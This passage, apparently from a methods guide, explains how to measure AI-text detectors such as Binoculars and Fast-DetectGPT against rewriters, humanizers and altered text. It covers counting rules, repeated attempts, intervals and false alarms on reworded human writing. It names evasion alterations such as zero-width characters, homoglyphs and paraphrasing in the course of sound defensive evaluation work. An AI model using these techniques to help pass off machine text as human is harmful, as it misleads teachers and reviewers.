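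By the *c*/*v* limit, if 80% of the altered texts are valid, Binoculars' catch rate of 30% on all of them means it catches at most 37.5% of the valid ones. If only half are valid, it catches at most 60% of them. Invalid texts could account for the whole drop from 74% only if fewer than 41% of the altered texts were valid and nearly all the flagged texts were among them, assuming that Binoculars caught the originals of the valid texts at the usual 74%. So synonym swaps very probably do help text evade Binoculars, but the size of the effect will be uncertain until people read a few hundred of the altered texts and judge whether they are valid.

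## Computing the catch rate

After the meaning check has separated the valid rewrites from the others, the tester can compute the catch rate. The same results can give several different rates, depending on how the tester counts them. The following example and its later extensions are invented.

A tester generates 1,000 machine texts, and the detector flags 900 of them at a threshold fixed in advance. A rewriter rewords each of the 900 once. The meaning check discards 120 of these rewrites. The detector had missed 100 of the discarded rewrites and flagged the other 20. Of the 780 valid rewrites, the detector still flags 468 and misses 312.

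It therefore flags 468/780, or 60%, of the valid rewrites. That is not a 60% catch rate on machine text, because the detector never flagged 100 of the 1,000 texts in the first place. If the 60% held for all 900 flagged texts, the detector would catch 540 of 1,000, or 54%. In general,

overall catch rate = share of originals flagged × share of those still flagged after rewriting.

The 54% assumes that every writer uses a rewriter, which is rarely true in practice.

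### Three ways to count a failed rewrite

The tester also has to decide how to handle the 120 flagged texts whose rewrites failed the meaning check. At least three rules are reasonable.

| Rule | Texts still caught | Share of the 900 flagged | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard nothing | 468 + 20 = 488 | 54.2% | 48.8% |
| Apply the rate on valid rewrites to every flagged text | 60% of 900 = 540 | 60.0% | 54.0% |
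| Submit the original when the rewrite fails | 468 + 120 = 588 | 65.3% | 58.8% |

The detector would catch 48.8% of texts if people submitted the rewriter's output without reading it, as some do. But 100 of the texts that escaped detection no longer mean the same thing as the originals, so this figure mixes the effect of rewording with the effect of changing the content.

The 54.0% estimates the share of the 1,000 texts that the detector would catch if every flagged text had a valid rewrite. This would fit a writer who asks for new versions until one keeps the meaning, then submits it. The estimate assumes that the detector would catch valid rewrites of the 120 texts that lack one at the same rate as it catches those of the other 780. The rate may differ if, for example, the rewriter fails mostly on texts full of names and figures. The detector would catch 46.8% of the 1,000 texts if it missed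 valid rewrites of all 120, and 58.8% if it caught them all.

The 58.8% also applies to a writer who tries the rewriter once, reads the result, and submits the original if the rewrite is no good. The detector catches all 120 of those originals because it had already flagged them. Counting them as caught is the right way to measure how much one use of the rewriter helps a careful writer.

Researchers who attack text classifiers have counted in this last way for years. In *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for such attacks, an attack succeeds only if it changes the classifier's output and meets the constraints on meaning. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 wrong before any attack, so the program attacked the other 157 and succeeded on 128. The attack success rate was 128/157, or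 81.5%, and the accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%. The two don't add up to 100% because they have different denominators.

*MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing AI-text detectors, also counts attack success only on texts that the detector first classified correctly, but it doesn't require the altered text to keep its meaning. In the invented example, the attack success rate would be 412/900 (45.8%) by *MGTEVAL*'s definition and 312/900 (34.7%) by TextAttack's.

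Anyone who publishes a catch rate therefore has to name the rule and the denominator. Without them, a reader could confuse the 54.2% in the table with the 54.0%, although they come from different rules applied to different sets of texts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests that try to make language models break their rules, and found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation.

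All three rules also assume that the 100 unflagged originals are submitted unchanged. A writer who can't see the detector's score would reword those too, and some might then score above the threshold. If 10 did, each figure in the last column would go up by one percentage point. The tester can estimate that number from rewrites of a sample of the unflagged texts.

### Several attempts at the same text

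A writer who can see the detector's score may ask for five rewrites of a text and submit any valid one that the detector does not flag. The detector therefore catches this writer's text only if it flags every valid rewrite.

Suppose the rewriter produces five valid rewrites of each flagged text, and the detector flags 60% of all the rewrites. The share of texts for which it flags all five depends on how the misses are spread across texts. If every rewrite independently has a 40% chance of escaping detection, that share is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If the detector misses every rewrite of 40% of the texts and flags every rewrite of the other 60%, the share is 60%, the same as with one rewrite per text. The share could also fall between these values, for instance if the detector has a 90% chance of flagging each rewrite for half the texts and a 30% chance for the other half.

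| How the texts differ | Average over all rewrites | Texts caught all five times |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same chance | 60% | 7.8% |
| Half at 90%, half at 30% | 60% | 29.6% |
| 60% always caught, 40% never | 60% | 60% |

The result of five attempts can't be calculated from the result of one, so the tester has to make all five and count. The catch rate could even be lower than 7.8%, because a rewriter that deliberately varied its versions could evade the detector more often than independent attempts would.

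Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the same problem with language models that get many tries at a task. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This formula fitted each task well. Over a whole set of tasks, the success rate usually approached 100% much more slowly, because a few tasks had a tiny *p* and stayed unsolved after a great many tries. Results from five rewrites per text may therefore be a poor guide to results from a hundred.

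An older result on text classifiers suggests that searching much longer for a successful rewrite can add very few successes. In 2020, Morris and colleagues compared two ways of searching for synonym swaps that fool a classifier of film reviews, both under strict rules about preserving meaning. One search queried the classifier about 27 times per review and succeeded on 10.6% of reviews. The other made over 4,400 queries per review and succeeded on 12.0%. These were directed searches, not independent rewrites, but the result is a reason not to assume that every text will fool a classifier after enough attempts.

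The average can also stay the same when the rewriter changes. Chouldechova and colleagues raised a language model's temperature, which makes its output more random. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts. Similarly, a rewriter running at a higher temperature could succeed no more often on average and still get many more texts past the detector when it has many attempts at each.

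A result from many attempts isn't comparable with a result from one. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method succeeded 89% of the time with 392 tries per request, and another succeeded 31% of the time with one try. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time.

Some details of the counting matter more with several attempts:

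- Five attempts are not the same as five valid rewrites. In the invented example, 312 of the 900 first attempts, or 34.7%, were both valid and missed by the detector. If further attempts were independent and had the same chance, the detector would still catch 0.653⁵, or 11.9%, of the flagged texts after five attempts, compared with 7.8% after five valid rewrites.
- The tester should check the meaning of every rewrite before looking for one that escaped. Someone who checks only the lowest-scoring rewrite will miss cases where that one fails the check but another is valid and also escapes.
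- Each attempt is another chance for the meaning check to let a bad rewrite through, so false escapes accumulate.
- A text may still have no valid rewrite after the last attempt. If the writer would then submit the original, the text counts as caught and stays in the denominator. Dropping it would leave only the texts that are easy to reword. Either way, the tester should report how many there were.

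A tester who has made more rewrites than needed can use them all. Suppose a text has ten valid rewrites and two of them escape. The chance that five picked at random include neither is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 22%. Averaging this chance over all texts gives a steadier estimate of the catch rate for five rewrites than using only each text's first five.

Successive rounds of rewriting count as one attempt, because the writer submits only the final version. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a RoBERTa detector with a cutoff of 0.5 still flagged 95% of machine texts after three rounds of rewriting by a Mistral model. This is weak evidence that the detector is robust, because the rewrites kept only 13.1% of the events in the original texts, so few of them are likely to have been valid.

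Suppose, for illustration, that 13.1% of those rewrites were valid. The 5% that escaped detection might all be valid, or none might be, so the catch rate on valid rewrites could be anywhere from 62% to 100%. If the writer submitted the original in place of each invalid rewrite, the catch rate would be between 95% and 100%, since the detector had flagged all the originals. Under either rule, the result hardly tests rewording that keeps the content.

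### The worst case for each text

When a tester uses several rewriters, the catch rate depends on how often they evade the detector on the same texts. Suppose a chatbot and a humanizer each produce a valid rewrite of every text, and the detector flags 60% of the rewrites from each. If both evade it on the same texts, a writer who tries both gains nothing, and the detector still catches 60% of texts. If they never evade it on the same text, the detector flags both rewrites for only 20% of texts.

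In *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for attacking machine-learning models, Goodfellow (2018) recommends taking the worst result for each example before averaging. His illustration has two examples and two attacks. One attack fools the model only on the first example, and the other only on the second. Each attack has a 50% success rate, but someone who tries both succeeds on both examples. If a hundred attacks each fooled the model on a different one of a hundred examples, a table of results would show a 1% success rate for every attack, while the worst-case success rate would be 100%.

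*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the same advice, partly because separate results often show one defence doing better against one attack and another against a second, so nobody can say which is more robust overall. The separate results still help identify which rewriter lowers the catch rate, but they can't replace the combined figure.

Goodfellow's approach assumes that the attacker can try every rewrite and see which ones work. A student with access to the university's detector can do this. For a student who must submit without testing first, the average over attempts is the right figure. The tester should report both figures and say which kind of writer each applies to.

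The worst case in a test is only the worst that the tester found. If all five rewrites of a text stay above the threshold, a sixth might not. As Goodfellow points out, a failed attack doesn't prove that an example is safe. The measured catch rate therefore probably overstates how often the detector would catch a writer with more patience or better tools.

### How uncertain the figure is

The simplest interval treats the 780 valid rewrites as independent. The standard error of the 60% catch rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 780), or 1.75 percentage points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 56.6% to 63.4%. For the 58.8% figure, which covers all 1,000 texts, the same method gives 55.7% to 61.9%.

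The three counting rules gave catch rates that differed by up to 10 points, about three times the margin of error. A reader therefore needs to know which rule the tester used, even when the interval is narrow.

Smaller tests are much less precise. Tufts and colleagues used 100 machine texts per model for each task. At the proportions in the invented example, 100 texts would yield 78 valid rewrites, and the interval around 60% would run from 49% to 71%. A margin of plus or minus 3 points requires about 1,020 valid rewrites, which means starting with about 1,310 machine texts.

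Several rewrites of one text provide less information than the same number of rewrites of different texts, because they share a subject, length and structure and their scores tend to move together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has the same difficulty with paraphrased questions. It cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

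*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a general formula that corrects for this. When every text has *m* rewrites, it simplifies to

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)),

where *p* is the catch rate, *n* is the total number of rewrites and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two rewrites of the same text. Take 780 texts with five valid rewrites each, half of them at 90% and half at 30%. Here *ρ* is 0.375, and the 3,900 rewrites are worth only 1,560 independent ones. The margin of error is 2.4 points, where a tester who ignored the grouping would report 1.5. The worst case for each text doesn't need this correction, because each text contributes a single result.

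The formula leaves out the sampling error of the threshold. A bootstrap can include both:

1. Draw human calibration texts at random with replacement, as many as in the original sample, and set the threshold again from their scores.
2. Draw 1,000 source texts with replacement, each with all its rewrites and the results of the meaning check.
3. Apply the new threshold to the originals and the rewrites, and compute the catch rate under the chosen rule.
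4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Drawing whole texts in the second step accounts for the correlation between rewrites of the same text. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason. If several models answered the same prompt, as in RAID, the tester should draw each prompt with all its texts, because texts on the same subject may also get similar scores.

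A new threshold also changes which originals the detector flags. If the new threshold is lower than the real one, some of the 100 unflagged texts become flagged, and the tester has no rewrites of them. The tester can solve this by also rewriting the texts that score just below the real threshold, down to the lowest threshold the bootstrap is likely to produce. The main result still uses only the texts above the real threshold.

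Refitting the threshold can noticeably widen an interval. Shill and Nandi's interval of 1 to 13 points for Binoculars' loss under DIPPER was calculated with refitting. Treating the two catch rates as if they came from separate samples of 720 texts, at a fixed threshold, would give about 1 to 11 points. The extra width is probably because the paraphrases' scores are closer together. When many scores lie near the threshold, a small shift moves many texts across it.

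A trial run with a known answer helps find mistakes that intervals don't account for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a comparison with no true effect. In a rewrite test, the equivalent is sending unchanged copies of the flagged originals through the whole process. The meaning check should accept them all, and the detector should flag them all. If the detector misses any, either the software is altering the texts or the detector's scores vary from run to run.

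### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors score the same rewrites, the tester should compare their scores text by text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language models in general, because some items are hard for every system, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one system's score on an item is subtracted from the other's.

Suppose a second detector flags the same 900 originals and 429 of the 780 valid rewrites, or 55%. Both detectors flag 400 rewrites, only the first flags 68, only the second flags 29, and neither flags 283. The first detector flags 39 more rewrites than the second, a difference of 5 percentage points. An interval that treats the two rates as unrelated runs from 0.1 to 9.9 points, so the second detector might be almost as good. For the paired interval, the tester gives each rewrite +1 if only the first detector flags it, −1 if only the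 second does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √780. The paired interval runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 points, half as wide as the first interval.

Real detectors won't flag the same originals. The tester can compare them only on texts that both flagged, though these will be easier to detect. The tester can also compare overall catch rates on all 1,000 texts, which requires a rewrite of every text that either detector flagged. If the rewriter uses each detector's score, the two detectors will be tested on different rewrites, but the tester can still pair the results by source text.

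Without such an analysis, a ranking can depend on one or two texts. In Li and colleagues' demonstration of MGTEVAL, Fast-DetectGPT caught 85% of unaltered machine texts and Binoculars caught 83% at a 1% false alarm rate. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, Binoculars led by 81% to 80%. The test set contained about 100 machine texts, so these leads amount to two texts and one text.

Comparing nine detectors with each other means testing 36 pairs. Even if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons and includes every pair, so nobody can report only the flattering ones.

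### What to report

Five counts from the example are enough to reproduce all three overall figures: 1,000 texts, 900 flagged, 780 valid rewrites, 468 of those still flagged, and 20 discarded rewrites still flagged. It is even better to publish a table with one row per rewrite, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct a poorly defined success rate afterwards without such detailed records. Shill and Nandi also ask for the mix of generators, results by text length, and a statement of whether the tester cleaned the texts. A complete result gives:

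- the detector and its version, the threshold, the target false alarm rate, and the actual rate on separate human texts, with the number of human texts in each set;
- the number of machine texts and how many the detector flagged before rewriting (900 of 1,000), broken down by generator, subject and length;
- the rewriter and its version, the number of attempts per text, and whether it could see the detector's score;
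- the tolerance and cutoff of the meaning check, with its measured error rates;
- the number of valid rewrites (780), the number discarded (120), and how many of the discarded ones the detector flagged (20);
- the number of texts with no valid rewrite (120);
- the catch rate on valid rewrites, with its interval (468 of 780, or 60.0%, from 56.6% to 63.4% at a fixed threshold);
- the overall catch rate, with its counting rule and interval (58.8% if the writer submits the original when the rewrite fails, from 55.7% to 61.9% at a fixed threshold);
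- with several attempts or several rewriters, both the average over rewrites and the share of texts for which no valid rewrite escaped;
- the method behind each interval, including what the tester resampled and whether the threshold changed with each resample.

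## Rewriting human text as well

Most rewrite tests leave the human texts unchanged. Li and colleagues assume that an adversary edits only machine text, reasoning that human writing is already trustworthy. Zhu and colleagues also paraphrased only machine text, using DIPPER, when they tested their calibration method. This is reasonable for measuring evasion, since a student who wrote her own essay has no reason to make it look human.

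Honest writers also correct their grammar, change the formatting or ask a chatbot to smooth the style. Shill and Nandi therefore argue that a test should make the same alterations to human text as to AI text. Otherwise the tester can't tell how often the detector would flag these writers' work as AI-generated.

### How the two-sided test works

Let *H* and *M* be the unaltered human and machine texts, *H*ₐ and *M*ₐ the same texts after alteration *a*, and *S* the detector's score. The usual one-sided test computes

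AUROC₁(*a*) = AUROC(*S*(*H*), *S*(*M*ₐ)),

the probability that an altered machine text scores higher than an unaltered human one. The two-sided test computes

AUROC₂(*a*) = AUROC(*S*(*H*ₐ), *S*(*M*ₐ)),

in which both texts have gone through the same alteration. Here are some invented scores for a paraphraser that pushes everything towards the upper middle of the scale:

| | Unaltered | Paraphrased |
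|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78 |
| Machine texts | 0.25, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.62, 0.68, 0.72, 0.76, 0.80 |

On unaltered text, the machine text scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. If the tester paraphrases only the machine texts, every machine text scores higher than every human text, and the AUROC rises to 1. If the tester paraphrases both groups, the machine text scores higher in only 18 pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.72. The apparent improvement came from comparing paraphrased text with unparaphrased text.

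AUROC doesn't measure how many human texts a detector wrongly flags, so Shill and Nandi also count the altered human texts that score above the threshold they set on unaltered human text. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 flags none of the original human texts and one of the five paraphrased ones.

A tester who has rewritten only flagged machine texts can't compute either AUROC fairly, because the sample lacks the machine texts that are hardest to detect. The two-sided AUROC requires rewriting a random sample of human texts and a random sample of machine texts. The false alarm rate on rewritten human text requires only the human rewrites, which should pass the same meaning check as the machine ones.

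### Results for 162 pairs

Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two corpora, RAID and DetectRL, and scored them with nine detectors. They used RAID's eleven alterations and DetectRL's six, and added one to DetectRL, inserting zero-width characters. This gives 99 detector-alteration pairs on RAID and 63 on DetectRL.

| Pairs of detector and alteration | RAID | DetectRL | Total |
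|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99 | 63 | 162 |
| AUROC rose when only machine text was altered | 22 | 17 | 39 |
| The rise was statistically significant | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| AUROC rose significantly when both groups were altered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC fell significantly when both groups were altered | 39 | 54 | 93 |

Shill and Nandi write that every significant one-sided gain became a significant loss in the two-sided test, but their detailed results show this for 29 of the 31 gains. In the other two, both on RAID, the two-sided AUROC was slightly but not significantly below the value for unaltered text. These two exceptions hardly weaken their conclusion that the gains came from altering only one group.

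Eighteen of the 31 gains have little to do with rewording. Sixteen of these come from zero-width characters or homoglyphs, one from extra spaces and one from inserted paragraph breaks. Of the other thirteen, twelve come from DIPPER and one from back-translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and back.

Back-translation shows how misleading it can be to rewrite only the machine texts. When Shill and Nandi back-translated only the machine texts in DetectRL, RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956. When they back-translated the human texts as well, it was 0.554, barely better than guessing. At the 1% threshold, RADAR flagged 43% of the back-translated machine texts and 37% of the back-translated human ones, so it was mostly reacting to the translation. People who write in their first language and machine-translate the text into English might face a similar risk of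 being wrongly flagged, although the test didn't include such writing.

The two-sided AUROC can also be higher than the one-sided AUROC. Synonym swaps lower the scores of both machine and human text, so comparing swapped machine text with unswapped human text exaggerates the drop in AUROC. On RAID, Binoculars' one-sided AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.67, while its two-sided AUROC fell only to 0.80. At a fixed threshold, Binoculars still missed most of the swapped machine texts, but it wrongly flagged almost none of the swapped human texts.

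Shill and Nandi's most dramatic results come from adding zero-width characters to human texts. Log-likelihood flagged 98% of the altered texts in RAID and all 1,440 in DetectRL. A better language model doesn't necessarily help. Fast-DetectGPT separated unaltered texts better with a pair of Falcon models than with GPT-Neo, but with Falcon it flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts in RAID, compared with 2% with GPT-Neo. These results are weak evidence about ordinary writers, because the alteration inserts so many invisible characters that hardly any three-letter sequence survives. Cleaning the text first brought log-likelihood's false alarm rate back to 1%.

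### False alarms on reworded human text

Cleaning can't undo rewording, so the false alarms on reworded text matter more. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector flagged after DIPPER paraphrased them or, in the last column, after a language model polished them. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

| Detector | RAID, paraphrased | DetectRL, paraphrased | DetectRL, polished |
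|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 14% | 8% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 15% | 7% | 12% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| Lastde | 1% | 12% | 9% |
| Log-likelihood | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Log-rank | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| RADAR | 3% | 12% | 9% |
| ChatGPT Detector | 7% | 1% | 5% |

On RAID, Binoculars flagged about 200 of the 1,440 paraphrased human texts. With that many texts, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, which is smaller than the differences between the corpora. RADAR, for example, flagged fairly few paraphrased human texts on RAID but 12% of those in DetectRL. A detector can also have a low false-positive rate because it flags hardly anything. Log-likelihood flagged almost no paraphrased human text on RAID, but it caught only 6% of the paraphrased machine text.

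Lighter changes did much less harm. RAID's eight other alterations include misspellings, British or American spellings, missing articles and synonym swaps, and none led any detector to flag more than 2% of human texts. Shill and Nandi give grammar correction as a reason for testing human text, but they never test it on its own. Their closest test is polishing, which can go well beyond grammar. Their results therefore show a risk for people whose text a language model has reworded, but provide much less evidence about people who only correct their grammar.

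There are other reasons for caution. The study is a preprint, and Shill and Nandi plan to release their data and code only after a journal or conference accepts it. Both corpora are in English and date from 2024. DIPPER is even older, and a current chatbot might push human text more or less far towards the threshold than DIPPER does. False alarms rose after rewording on both corpora, which have different texts and generators, so that finding is much firmer than any single percentage.

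### How much a flag is worth

A teacher who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the two error rates and on how common machine text is. If a share *π* of all texts is machine-written, the share of flags that are right is

*π* × catch rate ÷ (*π* × catch rate + (1 − *π*) × false alarm rate).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are machine-written and nobody has altered any of them. At Shill and Nandi's rates on RAID, Binoculars would flag 74 of the machine texts and 9 (1%) of the 900 human ones. So 74 of the 83 flags, or 89%, would be correct.

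Now suppose that every text, human or machine, has gone through DIPPER. Binoculars flags 68 of the machine texts and 126 (14%) of the human ones, so only 35% of its 194 flags are correct.

A one-sided test would not detect this change. It would combine the 68 flags on paraphrased machine texts with the 9 false alarms on unaltered human texts, so 88% of flags would still appear correct.

The result also depends heavily on the share of machine text:

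| Share of texts that are machine-written | Flags that are right, unaltered text | Flags that are right, everything paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 5% |

Paraphrasing human text makes a detector's flags less reliable even if, more realistically, only some human writers do it. Suppose one text in ten is machine-written and unaltered. If a tenth of the human writers use the paraphraser, 78% of flags are right, and if half of them do, 52% are. A polishing tool has much the same effect. On polished text in DetectRL, Binoculars catches 60% of machine texts and flags 14% of human ones. At those rates, 32% of flags are right if one text in ten is machine-written.

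All of this classifies a human text as human even after a model has reworded it, so flagging it counts as an error. That choice is disputable.

### The same flag as a hit and as a false alarm

*ARB* makes the opposite choice. It starts with 1,800 human-written news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four small open models each write a new text on the same topic, reword the human text, and reword their own text with much the same instructions. *ARB* counts all three results as text that a detector should flag. The table gives the share flagged at a 1% false alarm rate.

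| Detector | Written by a model | Model's text, reworded by the same model | Human text, reworded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

*ARB* reports the last column as a collapse in detection, because Binoculars misses 85% of the human texts that a model has reworded and flags only 15%. Shill and Nandi find a similar flag rate, 14%, but report it as many false accusations. The two studies use different texts and rewriters, yet they largely agree about what Binoculars does and disagree about whether it should flag human text that a model has reworded.

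Like *ARB*, Zha and colleagues treat paraphrased human text as text that detectors should flag. They say that detectors succeed on paraphrased machine text but fail on paraphrased human text, where failing means not flagging it. Someone who thinks that a reworded human essay is still human would consider most of those results correct.

*ARB* also suggests that a detector's score partly reflects who wrote the source. The same models reworded both human and machine texts, yet Binoculars flagged the reworded machine texts more than five times as often as the human ones. This may be because some features of the source, such as its structure, survive rewording. But the models also changed the human texts more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edit distance between source and rewrite was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for machine texts. The human texts also shrank by about 20%, and the machine texts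 by 11%. *ARB* acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of heavier editing.

### Lightly polished text

Calling an essay machine text is defensible if a model reworded all of it, but much harder to defend if the model changed only a few words. Saha and Feizi (2025) tested detectors on such text in *Almost AI, Almost Human*. They asked five models to polish 300 human texts from before language models were in wide use. They requested four degrees of change, from "extremely minor" to "major", and separately asked the models to change a set share of the words, from 1% to 75%. They then discarded any version whose embedding similarity to the original was below 0.85, which left 14,413 polished texts.

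GLTR, an older detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged 6.8% of the unedited human texts. It flagged 40.9% after extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. Among commercial detectors, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of texts after extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero flagged 65%.

These rates can't be compared directly with Shill and Nandi's, because Saha and Feizi chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, whereas Shill and Nandi fixed the false alarm rate at 1%. The most accurate threshold usually lies where human and machine scores overlap, so many human texts are just below it and a small change can push them over. This may explain why GLTR flagged 27% of texts after GPT-4o was asked to change only 1% of the words.

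The Llama 2 figures also need care, because the model may have done more than "extremely minor" editing. Saha and Feizi kept 1,152 of GPT-4o's polished texts but only 744 of the 1,200 that Llama 2 polished to the four degrees, because the rest of Llama 2's had drifted too far from the original. They conclude that detectors are biased against older and smaller models, but part of that bias may be a response to heavier rewriting.

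The amount of editing a model did often made little difference to how many texts were flagged. OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% when a model was asked to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was asked to change 75%. A high score from these detectors therefore doesn't show that a model did most of the writing.

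The problem also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best commercial detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 12% on human articles that a model had slightly polished.

### What the right label is

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, separate two questions that the word "AI-generated" tends to merge. The first is how the text was written, meaning who produced each word and what the writer asked the model to do. These are facts, though usually nobody records them. The second is which uses of AI are acceptable. The answer depends on the rule being applied, so two institutions can agree on every fact about an essay and still label it differently.

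One common rule is that a document counts as AI-generated if the share of its text that came from a model reaches a cutoff *τ*. Suppose a student writes 300 words of an essay and a model adds 100. The AI share is 25%, so the essay counts as AI-generated if *τ* is 20% and as human if *τ* is 50%. Dycke and colleagues point out that studies often don't state their cutoff, which makes their results hard to compare.

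Rewording makes this rule harder to apply. Dycke and colleagues label each word as human, AI or mixed. Mixed words include, for example, human words that a model has corrected. Their formula for the AI share counts only the AI words. If a model has corrected every sentence of an essay and all the words count as mixed, the formula, read literally, gives an AI share of zero. The share rises to 100% if the same words count as AI. For reworded text, how mixed words are counted can therefore matter more than the choice of *τ*.

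A rule can also depend on what the writer asked the model to do. Under what Dycke and colleagues call an intent-based definition, a model's sentence counts against the writer only if the request behind it broke the rule. Such a rule might allow "Fix the grammar in this paragraph" and forbid "write me a counterargument". Many people think about cheating in a similar way, but a detector's only input is the finished text, and an allowed request and a forbidden one can produce equally machine-like sentences.

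To study these definitions, Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write more than 350 texts in an editor that recorded every edit and every request to a model. A tester can use these records to work out the correct label under any definition and check a detector against it. The researchers found that detectors often do well under some definitions and badly under others.

Others want to replace the two labels with several. Saha and Feizi recommend labels for different degrees of AI involvement, and *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) builds a dataset with four classes. In its "low-AI" class, a model may make only minimal edits sentence by sentence, while in its "high-AI" class it may restructure sentences and change the style. A teacher would learn more from such labels than from "human" or "machine" if the detector can distinguish the classes, but someone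 still has to decide which classes are allowed.

### How the rule decides what counts as an error

Suppose one university forbids all use of AI, and another lets students use it for rewording as long as the content is their own. They would judge the same flag like this:

| Flagged text | All AI use forbidden | Rewording allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, unaltered | False alarm | False alarm |
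| Human text, reworded by a model | Correct | False alarm |
| Machine text, unaltered or reworded | Correct | Correct |

The rule can greatly change a detector's measured performance. Suppose each university receives 1,000 essays, made up of 100 unaltered machine texts, 180 human texts that a model has paraphrased, and 720 unaltered human texts. At the rates from RAID, Binoculars flags about 74 of the machine texts, 25 of the paraphrased texts and 7 of the unaltered human texts, or 106 in all.

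| | All AI use forbidden | Rewording allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that break the rule | 280 | 100 |
| Share of those that Binoculars flags | 35% | 74% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 3.6% |
| Flags that are right | 93% | 70% |

At the first university, Binoculars rarely flags anyone wrongly but misses two thirds of the violations. At the second, it catches most violations, but three in ten of its flags are for students who followed the rule. Neither university can use the other's figures, even though the essays and scores are identical.

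Conference organisers face this choice with peer reviews. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study at the machine-learning conference ICML, one survey respondent proposed that reviewers form all their judgements themselves and use a model only to refine the wording. This rule is clear to a conscientious reviewer, but it permits the kind of change that raises a detector's score. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that conferences cannot yet enforce such a rule.

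A complete ban makes the detector's task simpler, because any sign of AI assistance counts as a violation. The same paper reports that Pangram labelled about 93% of one set of humanized AI reviews either "AI" or "Mixed". Under a ban, either label correctly identifies these reviews as violations. If polishing is allowed, "Mixed" could describe either a model's review that someone has edited or a reviewer's own text that a model has polished. The paper also warns that a ban would mostly catch careless reviewers and push determined ones to try harder to evade detection. Many respondents in the ICML study preferred to hold reviewers responsible for whatever they sign, however they wrote it.

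The tester should therefore write down whether rewording is allowed before running the test. If it is, flags on reworded human text count as false alarms, and the human rewrites should come from the tools that honest writers use. The threshold may also need to change. In the example, it was set for 1% false alarms but produced 3.6%, because the calibration sample included no reworded texts. Adding reworded human texts to that sample, in the proportion expected in practice, would bring the rate back to about 1%, but the detector would then catch less machine text.

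If the institution forbids all AI use, reworded human texts count as violations, and the tester should report their catch rate separately because an average over all violations would mostly reflect how many of each kind were in the test. If the institution has no clear rule, the tester can report the share of reworded human texts that the detector flags without calling it a catch rate or a false alarm rate. About 500 such texts are enough to measure a rate near 14% to within three percentage points.

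## Reading a published catch rate

Most people who rely on a detector read catch rates published by a company or research group instead of running a rewrite test themselves. Those rates can range from 2% to 99% for a single product.

A clean catch rate is the share of unedited chatbot text that a detector flags. An adversarial catch rate is the share it flags after someone has tried to disguise the text. Someone estimating how many web pages are unedited chatbot output needs the clean rate. An examiner who suspects that a student used a humanizer needs an adversarial rate, preferably for that humanizer.

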